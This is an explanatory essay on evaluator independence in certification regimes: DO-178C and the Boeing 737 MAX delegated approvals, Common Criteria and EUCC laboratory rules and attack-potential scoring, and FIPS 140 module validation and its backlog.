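DO-178C lists what developers must do but does not directly explain why doing it makes an aircraft safe. In *Explicate ’78*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the missing argument as an assurance case. An assurance case is a structured argument that sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects the two.

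Engineers first analyse the hazards of the whole aircraft and write requirements for each system. Software developers turn these into high-level software requirements, then detailed requirements, then source code and finally the program that runs on board. At each step, DO-178C requires someone to check that the new item agrees with the one before it. The argument is that if every check succeeds, the program does what the system requirements specify.

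Following DO-178C makes the program correct, but it makes the aircraft safe only if the system requirements were sound. Aircraft makers address the soundness of those requirements under separate guidance on system development and safety assessment. DO-178C provides one link to that work by requiring software developers to tell the people responsible for the safety assessment when they add a requirement that does not come directly from the system requirements. But if the system engineers supply a dangerous requirement, 25 independent verifications at Level A can all succeed without removing the danger.

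Holloway and Graydon also found that the committees that wrote DO-178C and its predecessors agreed on many objectives without recording the reasons for them. This makes the independence rules hard to evaluate. For example, the tables call for no independence when testing the program against its high-level requirements, even at Level A, but do call for it when testing against its detailed requirements. There may be a good reason, such as the separate Level A objective that someone else must check the test procedures. Without a record, someone who wants to borrow the rules for another field cannot tell which distinctions came from experience and which from compromise. In the talk *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, Holloway (2015) warned of "grave dangers" in emphasising evidence over argument.

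### Delegated checking and the Boeing 737 MAX

A government authority must still accept that the developer has met the objectives and that the aircraft as a whole is safe. In the United States this is the FAA's job, but the law allows it to delegate much of the work to manufacturers' employees. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt directly with FAA specialists. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, under which a company runs a unit that acts on the FAA's behalf. Boeing received this authority in 2009 and selected, managed and paid the members of its unit. The unit grew to about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had fewer than 50.

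These delegates knew the aircraft well but had little managerial or financial independence, since their careers depended on the company whose designs they approved.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS, a flight-control function that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

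In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported that the documents Boeing had submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegates, which it linked to conflicting priorities and their working environment.

The US House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016 that measured that pressure. Of the delegates surveyed, 39% reported that they had experienced possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not establish that pressure changed any decision about MCAS. But Boeing commissioned it for its own use two years before the first crash, so neither hindsight nor hostility to the company can explain the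 answers.

The House committee also found cases in which information stayed inside Boeing. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. Pilots were usually assumed to respond within about four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA this result. In 2013, employees discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because a new function might bring more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's delegates at Boeing agreed with the plan. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. People inside the company had therefore seen important parts of the problem, and a more independent delegate would have helped mainly by passing on what they knew.

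Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a special committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that it was an appropriate and effective part of certification. The House committee's evidence also suggests that government evaluators can yield to pressure. It described FAA managers who overruled the agency's specialists and sided with Boeing on other safety questions, including the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. If the work had moved back to the FAA, the evaluators would no longer have depended on Boeing for their pay, but FAA managers could still have overruled their engineers.

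The 737 MAX crashes are weak evidence against DO-178C itself. Investigators did not trace them to code that departed from its requirements. The requirements let MCAS activate repeatedly and on the basis of one sensor, so a second programmer checking the code against them would have found that it complied. The errors were in the system design and the assumptions about pilots, at the point in Holloway and Graydon's chain that DO-178C takes as given.

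Boeing also rated the hazard too low, classing an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". Software whose worst failure is "major" needs only Level C, at which DO-178C requires no independent verification. This rating may not have set the level of the MCAS code, because flight-control software often needs a higher level for its other functions. The mistake still illustrates why ISO 26262 requires its strictest review for the hazard analysis.

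Congress changed the delegation system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit. The company may not interfere with the members' work, and they may contact FAA specialists directly. Before the FAA delegates work on certain critical design features, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. This requirement addresses the MCAS error more directly than any rule on independence.

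The act also set up an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture and its delegated unit. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit's management had reduced opportunities to interfere with the unit's members or retaliate against them. It found that retaliation was still possible, particularly in decisions about members' salaries and whom to furlough first.

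## Licensed laboratories and government certifiers in Common Criteria

Boeing employed and paid the engineers who approved parts of its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Under Common Criteria, evaluators work for a separate laboratory, which makes them more independent of the developer. But vendors usually pay the laboratories, and may also buy advice from them on preparing for an evaluation. The schemes therefore have rules on other dealings between laboratories and vendors.

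### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a company makes terminals where office staff log in to a network by typing a pass number, and it wants them certified in the European Union. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets the rules for EUCC, the EU's version of Common Criteria.

The company first writes a **security target**, which describes how people will use the product, the threats it faces and the security requirements the company claims it meets. The **target of evaluation** is what the evaluators will examine, which may be the whole terminal or only its login software. The certificate or public report must make clear which they examined.

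The vendor can choose its own requirements or take them from a **protection profile**, which sets requirements for a category of products without assuming a specific design. A profile makes it harder for the vendor to leave out an inconvenient threat. Because many later evaluations rely on the same profile, under EUCC only a public body, or another certifier with the national authority's approval for that profile, can certify it.

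The company also proposes an **assurance level**, which determines how thoroughly the evaluators must examine the product. Common Criteria has seven general levels, EAL1 to EAL7, and a separate five-step scale, AVA_VAN, for the vulnerability search. EUCC has only two levels of its own, "substantial" for AVA_VAN 1 and 2 and "high" for AVA_VAN 3 to 5. The company has to justify its choice by the risks of the product's intended use, and the certifier should check that the level fits those risks.

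Next, the vendor picks a laboratory. The international list, Common Criteria's *Licensed Laboratories*, has two entries for Canada, six for Germany and seven for Spain. Some firms work in several schemes, and atsec is listed under six countries. Vendors can therefore often choose the country as well as the laboratory, and critics say they use this freedom to find lenient evaluators.

The laboratory receives samples of the product, its documentation and, where necessary, its source code. The evaluators check the documents, test the security functions and look for vulnerabilities. When they find a problem or need an explanation, they write an **observation report**, and the developer can correct the product or the documents before the final verdict. Certifiers also write observation reports, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria program requirements and procedures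 for testing laboratories* (2025) requires a new laboratory to show in a trial evaluation that it can respond to them.

The laboratory then sends its evaluation technical report to the certifier, who checks that the report matches the evidence and that the evaluators applied the criteria correctly. If neither the laboratory nor the certifier objects, the certifier issues a certificate, normally valid for at most five years, and publishes a certification report with the configuration the evaluators tested and the assumptions they made about its use. The company may remove trade secrets from the public version of the security target but must leave in the threats, assumptions, objectives and requirements. Buyers can therefore find out what the evaluation was meant to cover, even though they do not see the laboratory's full report.

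### What laboratories may not do, and what they must disclose

Laboratories in these schemes must be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 or at least meet its requirements. That standard applies to laboratories of every kind, so a supplement, ISO/IEC TS 23532-1, adds rules for Common Criteria work. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2021) bars people from evaluating any product, security target or protection profile that they developed or advised on. The evaluator and the product's developers must also belong to different organisations.

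The ban on advice applies to individual evaluators, not to their employer. One employee can help a vendor write its security target while a colleague evaluates the product, as long as the laboratory keeps them apart. ISO/IEC requires physical and electronic barriers between evaluators and consultants. These barriers can stop a consultant from influencing the verdict directly, but the laboratory still earns money from both jobs and would look bad if a product it had helped prepare failed.

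Canada also lets a laboratory's staff advise a sponsor whose product their colleagues evaluate, but the laboratory needs procedures to prevent conflicts of interest between the two groups. It also needs procedures to stop its managers from unduly influencing results. If a parent company controls the laboratory, the laboratory must show that the parent cannot influence an evaluation or see a vendor's secrets. It must tell the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security about any change in ownership or management within ten working days. These rules deal mainly with pressure from inside the laboratory's corporate group.

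Japan's scheme, run by the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), relies on signed declarations. For each evaluation, a manager at the laboratory must complete IPA's *Checklist for Impartiality and Independence of Evaluation (Evaluation Facility)* (2021). The manager has to confirm that the laboratory and the developer belong to different corporations, and the form has no box for any other answer. A laboratory that wants an exception must give the certifier evidence of its impartiality beforehand.

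The laboratory need only disclose and explain most other ties. It must report any obligations to the developer's business, any help it gave with the security target or other evidence, and any manager who oversees both that help and the evaluation. It must also show that these ties do not affect the evaluation. If it has a financial relationship with the developer, it must prove that no money passes between them "except for fees related to the evaluation". It is unclear from the form whether payment for help with documents counts as such a fee.

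Each evaluator also completes IPA's *Checklist for Impartiality and Independence of Evaluation (Evaluator)*. In principle, nobody who helped develop the product or prepare its evidence may evaluate it. Evaluators must disclose any financial ties to the developer's company, such as earlier employment, even if these ended long ago. The laboratory's own manager, who needs evaluators for the job, approves the form and is therefore the first to judge whether an evaluator has a conflict.

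Under *Licensing of Evaluation Facilities* (2021), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, laboratories must, without exception, have procedures for identifying conflicts of interest and keeping them from harming the quality of evaluations. The procedures "should" also keep anyone off an evaluation who, within the past two years, has helped the supplier design the product or advised it on overcoming obstacles to certification. This is the most specific of the conflict rules, but "should" makes it a recommendation, and a laboratory may take another course if it can justify doing so.

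| Rules | Forbidden | Acceptable with separation, disclosure or justification |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 23532-1 | Developer and evaluator in the same organisation; one person advising on a product and evaluating it | Advice from other staff of the laboratory |
| Canada | Undue influence from managers or a parent company | Advice from other staff; ownership by a parent company |
| Japan | In principle, developer and laboratory in the same corporation; evaluators who helped with the product or its evidence | Advice from other staff; an evaluator's past ties to the developer |
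| Sweden | Conflicts of interest that harm the quality of evaluations | Evaluators who worked with the supplier within the past two years |

None of these rules treats the evaluation fee itself as a conflict of interest or prevents the vendor from choosing the laboratory. They address technical independence and, in part, managerial independence, but largely do not cover financial independence or who appoints the laboratory.

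Certifiers enforce the rules mainly through their power over a laboratory's licence. In Canada and Sweden, a new laboratory must complete a trial evaluation under the certifier's close supervision. Sweden can license a laboratory even if the trial product does not get a certificate, so the laboratory has less reason to pass that product. Canadian evaluators must also pass the certifier's exam. For each evaluation, CSEC independently works out what skills the team needs and can ask the laboratory to justify its choice of people.

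After that, Swedish laboratories face a yearly assessment. CSEC may suspend a laboratory that breaks the rules if the problem looks fixable within about six months, and may withdraw the licence for a serious breach. Canada can revoke its approval if a laboratory does not correct deficiencies in time or harms the scheme's reputation with poor work. These penalties are strong, but the certifier must first notice the problem. A certifier can spot a badly argued report fairly easily, but the report may not show that an evaluator stopped looking too early.

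### How evaluators look for vulnerabilities

From AVA_VAN.2 upwards, evaluators must search for weaknesses themselves and design their own penetration tests, which are attempts to break the product's security. *CEM:2022* (2022), the current edition of the Common Criteria evaluation methodology, sets out the steps.

At AVA_VAN.2, evaluators search public sources and the developer's documents for possible weaknesses. They consider whether an attacker could bypass the protections, tamper with them, attack them directly (for example, by guessing a password) or learn secrets by monitoring the product. They also consider whether unclear instructions could lead users to set up the product insecurely. They list the possible weaknesses, write tests that another evaluator could repeat, and run them. They may also improvise tests when a result surprises them.

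AVA_VAN.3 adds a focused search through the detailed design and a sample of the source code or hardware design. For example, an evaluator who finds an unnecessarily complicated interface would look there for mistakes. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, evaluators must plan the search in advance and cover all the design evidence.

The level also determines how much of the research literature evaluators need to know. At AVA_VAN.1 and 2, they should follow security mailing lists and bulletins but do not need to know specific conference papers or university theses. From AVA_VAN.3, their search should also cover such papers and theses. A laboratory could therefore follow the rules at the lower levels and miss an attack that academics had already published.

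The developer's documents include an explanation of how the product protects itself, which the methodology treats as the developer's vulnerability analysis. Evaluators should use this as a basis for their search, since it saves time and gives them information that an outside attacker would struggle to get. But it may also steer them towards attacks that the developer has already considered, which weakens their technical independence. The requirement to consider several general types of attack partly offsets this.

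At AVA_VAN.2, evaluators need to test only for attacks within reach of someone with "Basic" ability and resources. If they discover a harder attack, they record it as a **residual vulnerability** in the laboratory's report to the certifier, and the product can still pass. EUCC's list of required contents for the public report does not mention residual vulnerabilities, so buyers may not hear of them.

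### Scoring an attack

Evaluators use **attack potential**, a score for the effort and resources that an attack requires, to decide whether the attack is too hard to count against the product. The points below come from Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2017). The 2022 edition has the same five factors. Most new evaluations have had to use the 2022 edition since July 2024, but those that claim "exact conformance" to a protection profile may start under the older edition until the end of 2026, according to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024).

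| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight and 4 for up to a month; each of the next three months adds 3 (7, 10, 13) and each of the two after that adds 2 (15, 17); anything beyond six months scores 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
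| Access to the product | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

The evaluators add the points for each attack that works and compare the total with a second table:

| Total for a successful attack | Attacker needed | Product resists attackers up to | Levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | No rating | None |
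| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |

The easiest successful attack decides the outcome. If a vendor claims AVA_VAN.5 and an attack rated at 21 points succeeds, the product fails, although it could have met AVA_VAN.4. The evaluators must also consider whether several minor weaknesses can be combined into an easier attack.

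The methodology includes an example with terminals like those of our imaginary company. Staff choose pass numbers of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 4567 or 7654. The sixth wrong guess locks the terminal for an hour, but the count of wrong guesses resets after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking it.

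The evaluators assume the worst case, in which the user has chosen only four digits. There are

10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040

four-digit numbers without a repeated digit. Seven of these are rising runs and seven are falling runs, which leaves 5,026. On average, the attacker has to try half of them, or 2,513. At one guess a minute this takes just under 42 hours.

That is more than a day but less than a week, so time scores 1 point. The attacker needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, and nobody controls access to the terminals, so the other factors score 0. The total is 1, and the product fails at every level. (The methodology describes the access as "easy", which would add another point under its own table, but the product would still fail.)

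Evaluators can use the same method to test possible improvements. If every pass number had to have six digits, there would be 151,190 possibilities, and an average attack would take about 52 days. Time would then score 7 points, which is still too low. If the count of wrong guesses also took ten minutes to reset, the attack would take about 105 days and score 13. The product would resist a Basic attacker and could meet AVA_VAN.2.

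But in the example the terminal locks, not the user's account. If each terminal keeps its own count, ten people at ten terminals could divide up the numbers and finish in about 11 days. Needing more people of the same skill adds no points for expertise, so the total drops to 2 and the product fails again. The score depends on the best attack the evaluators think of, so an evaluator who considered only one terminal would have passed the product.

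The scores also leave room for judgement. Common Criteria describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators choose a number between two steps in the table. Evaluators often estimate the effort of a full attack instead of carrying it out. Two honest laboratories could reasonably give the same attack 13 and 14 points, and that difference decides whether a product meets AVA_VAN.3. A laboratory that wanted to please a vendor would have the same leeway. Certifiers can impose their own scoring guidance to reduce such differences, and EUCC has separate documents for smart cards and for hardware in protective casings, such as payment terminals.

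### Who checks the certifiers

Under mutual recognition, a certifier that approves weak reports affects buyers in every country that accepts its certificates, so those countries have a reason to insist on common rules. For some technologies, including network devices and disk encryption, a certificate can support mutual recognition only if the certifier has applied shared instructions, which Common Criteria's *CCRA Supporting Documents* calls mandatory supporting documents. These instructions make evaluations more comparable but do not show whether a certifier reads reports carefully.

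EUCC requires peer assessment of each certifier that issues certificates at the "high" level. Experts from other certifiers must carry it out at least every five years. The team has at least two experts, from certifiers in different EU countries, and normally visits in person. It studies the certifier's procedures and at least two of its "high" product evaluations. When an assessment covers a specialised field such as smart cards, the team also visits the laboratories and interviews their evaluators about particular attack methods.

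The certifier can comment on a draft report and must commit to correcting any shortcomings. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group, which brings together national authorities, then gives an opinion on the final report. If the certifier does not correct the shortcomings in time, the group can issue a negative opinion and publish it with the report.

Peer assessors know the work well and do not depend on the vendor's fee. But the certifier under assessment submits the list of products from which the team draws its cases, so it can leave out evaluations it would prefer not to discuss. The assessors' own employers will also face peer assessment, which may discourage harsh findings. Publishing the reports limits both problems somewhat, because outsiders can see which certifiers were criticised.

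For the EU to recognise another country's certificates under EUCC, that country needs a public supervisory authority that is independent in structure, decision-making and funding from the bodies it supervises. But EUCC has no equivalent rule requiring laboratories to be financially independent of vendors.

### EUCC in late 2026

The EU's Common Criteria certification scheme, EUCC, has applied since 27 February 2025 and replaces national schemes for the products it covers. Evaluations already begun under those schemes had to finish by late February 2026. EUCC builds on an older European agreement that 17 member states used and remains voluntary for vendors, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme on Common Criteria (EUCC)*.

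Vendors cannot assess their own products under EUCC at any level. Laboratories and certifiers must operate independently of each other, and both need accreditation. Laboratories must be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 together with the Common Criteria supplement, so the European rules also bar a laboratory from evaluating a product it has advised on.

To work at the "high" level, both the laboratory and the certifier also need authorisation from the national authority. The authority tests their competence directly, which conflict-of-interest forms cannot do, by interviewing their staff and reviewing at least one pilot project from each. The laboratory must show that it can test products against skilled and well-resourced attackers. Certification at AVA_VAN.4 or 5 normally requires an agreed evaluation method for that type of product, and a certifier that wants an exception needs the national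 authority's approval.

Each year, national authorities must select at least 4% of EUCC certificates for review, based on risk. But the certifier that issued the certificate carries out the review, with help from the laboratory that did the original evaluation. That laboratory may be slow to notice or admit that it missed something. The authority can also investigate for itself, and if it finds that a laboratory has broken the rules, it can have another laboratory retest the affected products.

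When a new vulnerability is discovered, the vendor must first analyse its impact, calculate the attack potential where applicable, and report to the certifier or national authority if the product probably no longer meets the terms of its certificate. If attackers at the certified level could exploit the flaw and the vendor cannot fix it, the certifier must withdraw the certificate. This gives the vendor a reason to score the attack as more difficult than it is. Certifiers do not rely only on the vendor's judgement, because they can ask for the vendor's information and must monitor vulnerability reports themselves.

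A certifier may also suspend a certificate, usually for up to 42 days, while the vendor deals with a problem. The vendor must tell its customers and stop advertising the product as certified, although the certificate formally remains valid.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), in force since 29 December 2025, clarified what happens when a vendor changes a certified product. A minor change does not reduce the assurance expressed in the certificate and generally needs no new evaluation of the product's security functions. A major change might reduce that assurance, so the laboratory has to evaluate the product again. Fixing an exploitable vulnerability counts as a major change because the repair could introduce another fault. If the certificate covers the vendor's patching process, the vendor can release a patch for a critical flaw while the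 laboratory re-evaluates the product.

The same amendment requires ENISA to publish the security target for every certificate, in English. ENISA already had to publish certificates, certification reports and notices of suspension or withdrawal. Buyers in the EU can therefore compare what a vendor claimed with what the certifier confirmed. ENISA does not have to publish evaluations that failed or that the vendor abandoned.

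## Accredited laboratories and automated tests in FIPS 140

FIPS 140 leaves evaluators less to decide than Common Criteria does, partly because it covers only cryptography. A government server also generates some of the tests and checks the results, though vendors still choose and pay the laboratory.

### Modules and levels

A **cryptographic module** is the hardware or software that encrypts data, creates keys or checks digital signatures, inside a boundary that the vendor defines. It can be a whole product, such as an encrypted disk, or part of one, such as the code library a phone uses for encryption. The certificate covers only what is inside the boundary. Researchers broke banking software that ran on the IBM 4758, although the device itself had the highest rating.

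US agencies that need encryption must use validated modules. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), data encrypted by any other module counts as unprotected plaintext. A vendor without a certificate therefore has little chance of selling encryption to the US government.

The current version, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from one international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and its tests from another, ISO/IEC 24759, as NIST explains. The requirements fall into 11 areas, including self-tests and the handling of keys. They get stricter over four levels, most visibly in physical protection and in how users log in:

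| Level | Physical protection | What users must prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | Nothing |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | That they hold a permitted role |
| 3 | A strong enclosure; the module erases its keys if someone opens a cover | Who they are |
| 4 | Detection of attacks from any side, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Who they are, in more than one way |

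The physical requirements do not apply to software-only modules. For hardware, NIST's suggested test tools include utility knives, dentist's picks, a hammer and a heat gun.

The test standard breaks the requirements into assertions, statements that must be true of the module. For each assertion, it specifies what evidence the vendor must supply and what the tester must do. FIPS 140 testers therefore mostly work through a list, while Common Criteria evaluators must also do their own search for weaknesses. A list makes laboratories' results easier to compare, but a module can pass every test and still have a weakness that no assertion covers.

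### From the laboratory to the validation authority

The certifier is the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run together. Once a vendor has hired a laboratory, the programme answers the vendor's questions about its module only through that laboratory. If the vendor and the laboratory cannot agree, the vendor may write to the programme directly but must copy the laboratory.

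When testers find a failure, they tell the vendor, who corrects the module or its documents and sends them back. The laboratory submits a report only when it judges that the module meets every requirement, and it faces penalties for submitting a report on a module that does not. The programme therefore normally receives only passing reports. A public list named 225 modules under test on 28 November 2026, but NIST describes it as "a marketing service for vendors", and vendors can stay off it. If a module disappears from the list without a certificate, buyers cannot tell whether it failed or the vendor lost interest.

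The laboratory pays NIST a fee for the review, while Canada charges nothing. Reviewers read the report and send comments to the laboratory, which consults the vendor and replies. This continues until the reviewers have no more comments. The programme then issues a certificate, normally for five years.

NIST's accreditation programme checks the laboratories, with help from the certifier. Testers must pass an exam of about 100 questions and retake it every four years. The accreditation handbook, *NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022), also describes a practical test. The laboratory receives a product built with deliberate faults and must find them and name the requirements they break. This measures competence more directly than a check of procedures, but the laboratory knows it is being tested and may work harder than usual.

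Accredited laboratories receive penalty points for bad submissions. A basic mistake in procedure adds one point, a seriously incomplete report adds two or three, and a module with a security flaw adds five. If a laboratory reaches 12 points within two years, which takes three flawed modules or four to six seriously incomplete reports, the certifier recommends suspending its accreditation. The points give a laboratory a reason to be strict with a paying client, provided someone later finds the flaws it misses.

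### What help a laboratory may give

A laboratory may not test a module if it designed or coded any part of it, wrote original documents for it, or has an ownership or other vested interest in it. This rule is stricter than the Common Criteria supplement, which bars only the individuals who did such work.

But Moore and colleagues also require strict physical and electronic separation of testers from product developers and the "company's consultant teams". This implies that a laboratory's parent company may employ such people. How much the ban prevents therefore depends on which parts of the company count as the laboratory.

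Laboratories may explain the standards to a vendor at any time, even while the vendor is designing the module. Such explanation can come close to design work. Intertek's sales page *FIPS 140-3 is the de-facto standard to certify cryptography* offers "design consulting", in which staff discuss whether a planned module is likely to pass. A laboratory seems to be allowed to tell a vendor why a design would fail, but drawing up the replacement would bar it from testing the module.

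The management manual allows a laboratory to write several documents that the standard expects from the vendor, including the public security policy and the finite state model, which describes the module's possible states and how it moves between them. The laboratory may write them only after the vendor has finished designing and developing the module, and only by reorganising information the vendor already has. It must also tell the certifier and keep a record that traces each document to its sources.

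Source code counts as one of those sources, which weakens the safeguard. A tester normally compares the vendor's description of the module with what the code does, and a mismatch might expose a mistake. If the laboratory wrote the description from the code, the two will probably agree even where the code is wrong.

Moore and colleagues allow a "first-party" laboratory to belong to the company that made the product, if it is organisationally independent. Their handbook covers several testing programmes, however, and the manual for module validation is stricter. It requires the laboratory to have completely separate management from the vendor and to own no part of it. It does not expressly cover a laboratory owned by the vendor, but the rule on separate management would probably exclude one. A third-party laboratory must have no financial interest in the work "other than its conformance testing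 and/or validation fees", so the fee itself does not count as a conflict here either.

Complaints get less independent treatment. Anyone, including a competitor or an academic, can argue that a validated module breaks a requirement. The certifier forwards the complaint to the laboratory that tested the module, and the laboratory may consult the vendor before it gives an opinion. The certifier makes the decision, but the first opinion comes from the laboratory that missed the alleged fault and could receive penalty points for it.

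### Tests with known answers

Each approved encryption algorithm in a module normally needs a certificate of its own, and here software does most of the evaluator's work. NIST's Automated Cryptographic Validation Testing System works as follows:

1. The tester tells the server which algorithms, key lengths and options the product supports.
2. The server generates inputs for them and sends these to the tester.
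3. The product processes the inputs, and the tester returns its outputs.
4. The server compares the outputs with the correct ones. A single mismatch is a failure.

The standard for AES, a widely used cipher, includes a worked example in hexadecimal digits. With the key 000102030405060708090a0b0c0d0e0f, the input 00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff must become 69c4e0d86a7b0430d8cdb78070b4c55a. A product that gets one digit wrong does not implement AES correctly, and no laboratory can decide otherwise. The test server also generates its own inputs, so a vendor cannot pass by storing the published answers.

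In the automated tests, the tester does not choose the inputs, judge the outputs or decide when to stop. A strict laboratory and a lenient one should get the same result, so the tester's independence matters much less than in other parts of the evaluation.

Evaluator independence still matters somewhat, because the test server receives only the answers. A dishonest vendor could produce them with a different program, so someone has to confirm that the tested code is the code in the product.

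The server can also miss rare faults. If a product gives a wrong answer for one input in 100, a test with 1,000 random inputs will almost certainly expose the fault, since the chance of missing it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But if the fault affects one input in a million, the same test will miss it 99.9% of the time.

Some requirements concern behaviour that the outputs do not reveal. In GCM, a common way of using AES, a product must never use the same starting value twice with the same key, because an attacker could exploit the repetition. The server can confirm that the product encrypts correctly with a given starting value, but not that it will always choose a new one. NIST makes the laboratory responsible for checking requirements that the automated tests do not cover.

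The method cannot work where nobody knows the right answer beforehand, as with attacks on machine learning. The same problem arises in cryptography with the entropy source, the part of a module that supplies unpredictable numbers for making keys. Statistical tests can reject an obviously biased source, but numbers from a formula can look random and still be predictable to an attacker who knows the formula and its starting value. The laboratory must therefore submit a written assessment of the source for reviewers to judge.

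Getting an entropy certificate can take longer than the automated testing. In 2026 Geomys, which maintains the cryptographic module for the Go programming language, had its algorithm certificate and had finished functional testing, but it could not submit the module because it was still waiting for the entropy certificate.

### Shorter reviews and shorter queues

The government's review has often been the slowest step. In September 2025 its list held 236 modules. Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, estimated that about 15 people worked on the programme and counted seven new certificates in August and September. At that rate, clearing the list would have taken more than five years.

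A module can spend most of the delay waiting for its review to start. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module records 341 days on the MIP list up to May 2026. For the first 250, no reviewer had started on it. The module then spent about 51 days with the reviewers and 40 with the laboratory. Shortening its own review would have saved little time, but shorter reviews of the modules ahead of it could have saved months.

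The programme first tried a lighter review in February 2024, when it announced **interim validation**. Reviewers relied more on the laboratory's submission and checked less themselves. In exchange, the certificate lasted two years instead of five, and a vendor could gain the other three through a follow-up submission. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reports that only 19 modules had completed validation under FIPS 140-3 at the time of the announcement. The public entry carried an "Interim Validation" label, according to guidance hosted by HCAI, a California health agency, so buyers could see that the module had received a lighter review.

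atsec (2024), itself a testing laboratory, acknowledged that these certificates gave "reduced assurance". The programme stopped accepting interim submissions after 1 December 2024. Testing companies disagree about how much the measure helped. atsec described the queue as much improved by then, while Lawlor found that waiting times had not fallen significantly.

Lawlor also reported a second attempt in October 2025, which was to narrow the reviews of some modules, such as Level 1 software, and eliminate the queue by mid-2026. Early in 2026 the programme's manager, David Hawes, said that the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, despite staff losses. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) adds that the latest 30 validations took an average of 348 days.

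By 26 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* had shrunk to 181 modules, 173 of them listed by name. Only 13 of those were waiting for a first review, and nine of the 13 had joined the queue in the past month. Reviewers were working through 69 others, and laboratories had returned another 20 with replies to the reviewers' comments. A further 51 were waiting for a laboratory to reply, so faster government reviews alone would not clear the list.

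Delay also weakens security. NIST (2019) scheduled all certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to move to a "historical" list on 22 September 2026, and Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline* confirms that the move went ahead. Agencies may keep using historical modules if they accept the risk. In July, 285 replacement modules were still under review and 234 were in laboratories, according to FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use. FedRAMP told cloud providers that they could either keep a historical module or switch early to one still under review, and record the choice as a risk. The queue had led FedRAMP to tolerate modules that another government programme treats as providing no protection.

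A long queue can also discourage vendors from fixing their modules, because a module loses its validation if the vendor changes it without resubmitting it to the programme. NIST reduces this problem with a separate type of submission for fixing publicly known vulnerabilities and separate queues for smaller reviews.

It is hard to say how much the lighter reviews reduce security. That depends on how often a full review catches a flaw that the laboratory missed. In May 2025 NIST was still working out how to collect useful statistics after the change to FIPS 140-3.

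### Automating the rest of the validation

NIST now wants to automate more of module validation. *New Publication* (2026), from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), invited comments until 1 June on a draft describing the new system. atsec has tried a demonstration version. The laboratory enters the module's features and intended security level, and the server lists the tests that apply. The laboratory then uploads its evidence for each test, and the server checks the module's algorithm and entropy certificates against NIST's records.

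Checking reports automatically should catch missing tests and inconsistent paperwork, so reviewers would no longer have to search hundreds of pages for them. But most of the evidence would still be a tester's account of what happened. A server can confirm that the report includes a result for the tamper seal, but not that anyone tried hard to lift the seal without leaving a mark.

Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe the goal as tools that would let organisations test their own cryptographic products and report the results directly to NIST. Algorithm tests would lose little independence, because the server holds the correct answers, but the result for a tamper seal would be the vendor's own report on its product.

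## When the vendor pays for and chooses the laboratory

Three works from the University of Cambridge argue that evaluations are weaker when the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, as it usually does under Common Criteria and FIPS 140. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson wrote in 2012 about banking equipment. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, wrote about industrial control systems. Anderson (2020), in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of his security textbook, brought the argument up to date. It has four premises:

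1. Laboratories need repeat business from vendors.
2. Vendors prefer an easy pass.
3. Vendors can tell which laboratories are easy.
4. Oversight by certifiers and accreditation bodies does not undo the effect.

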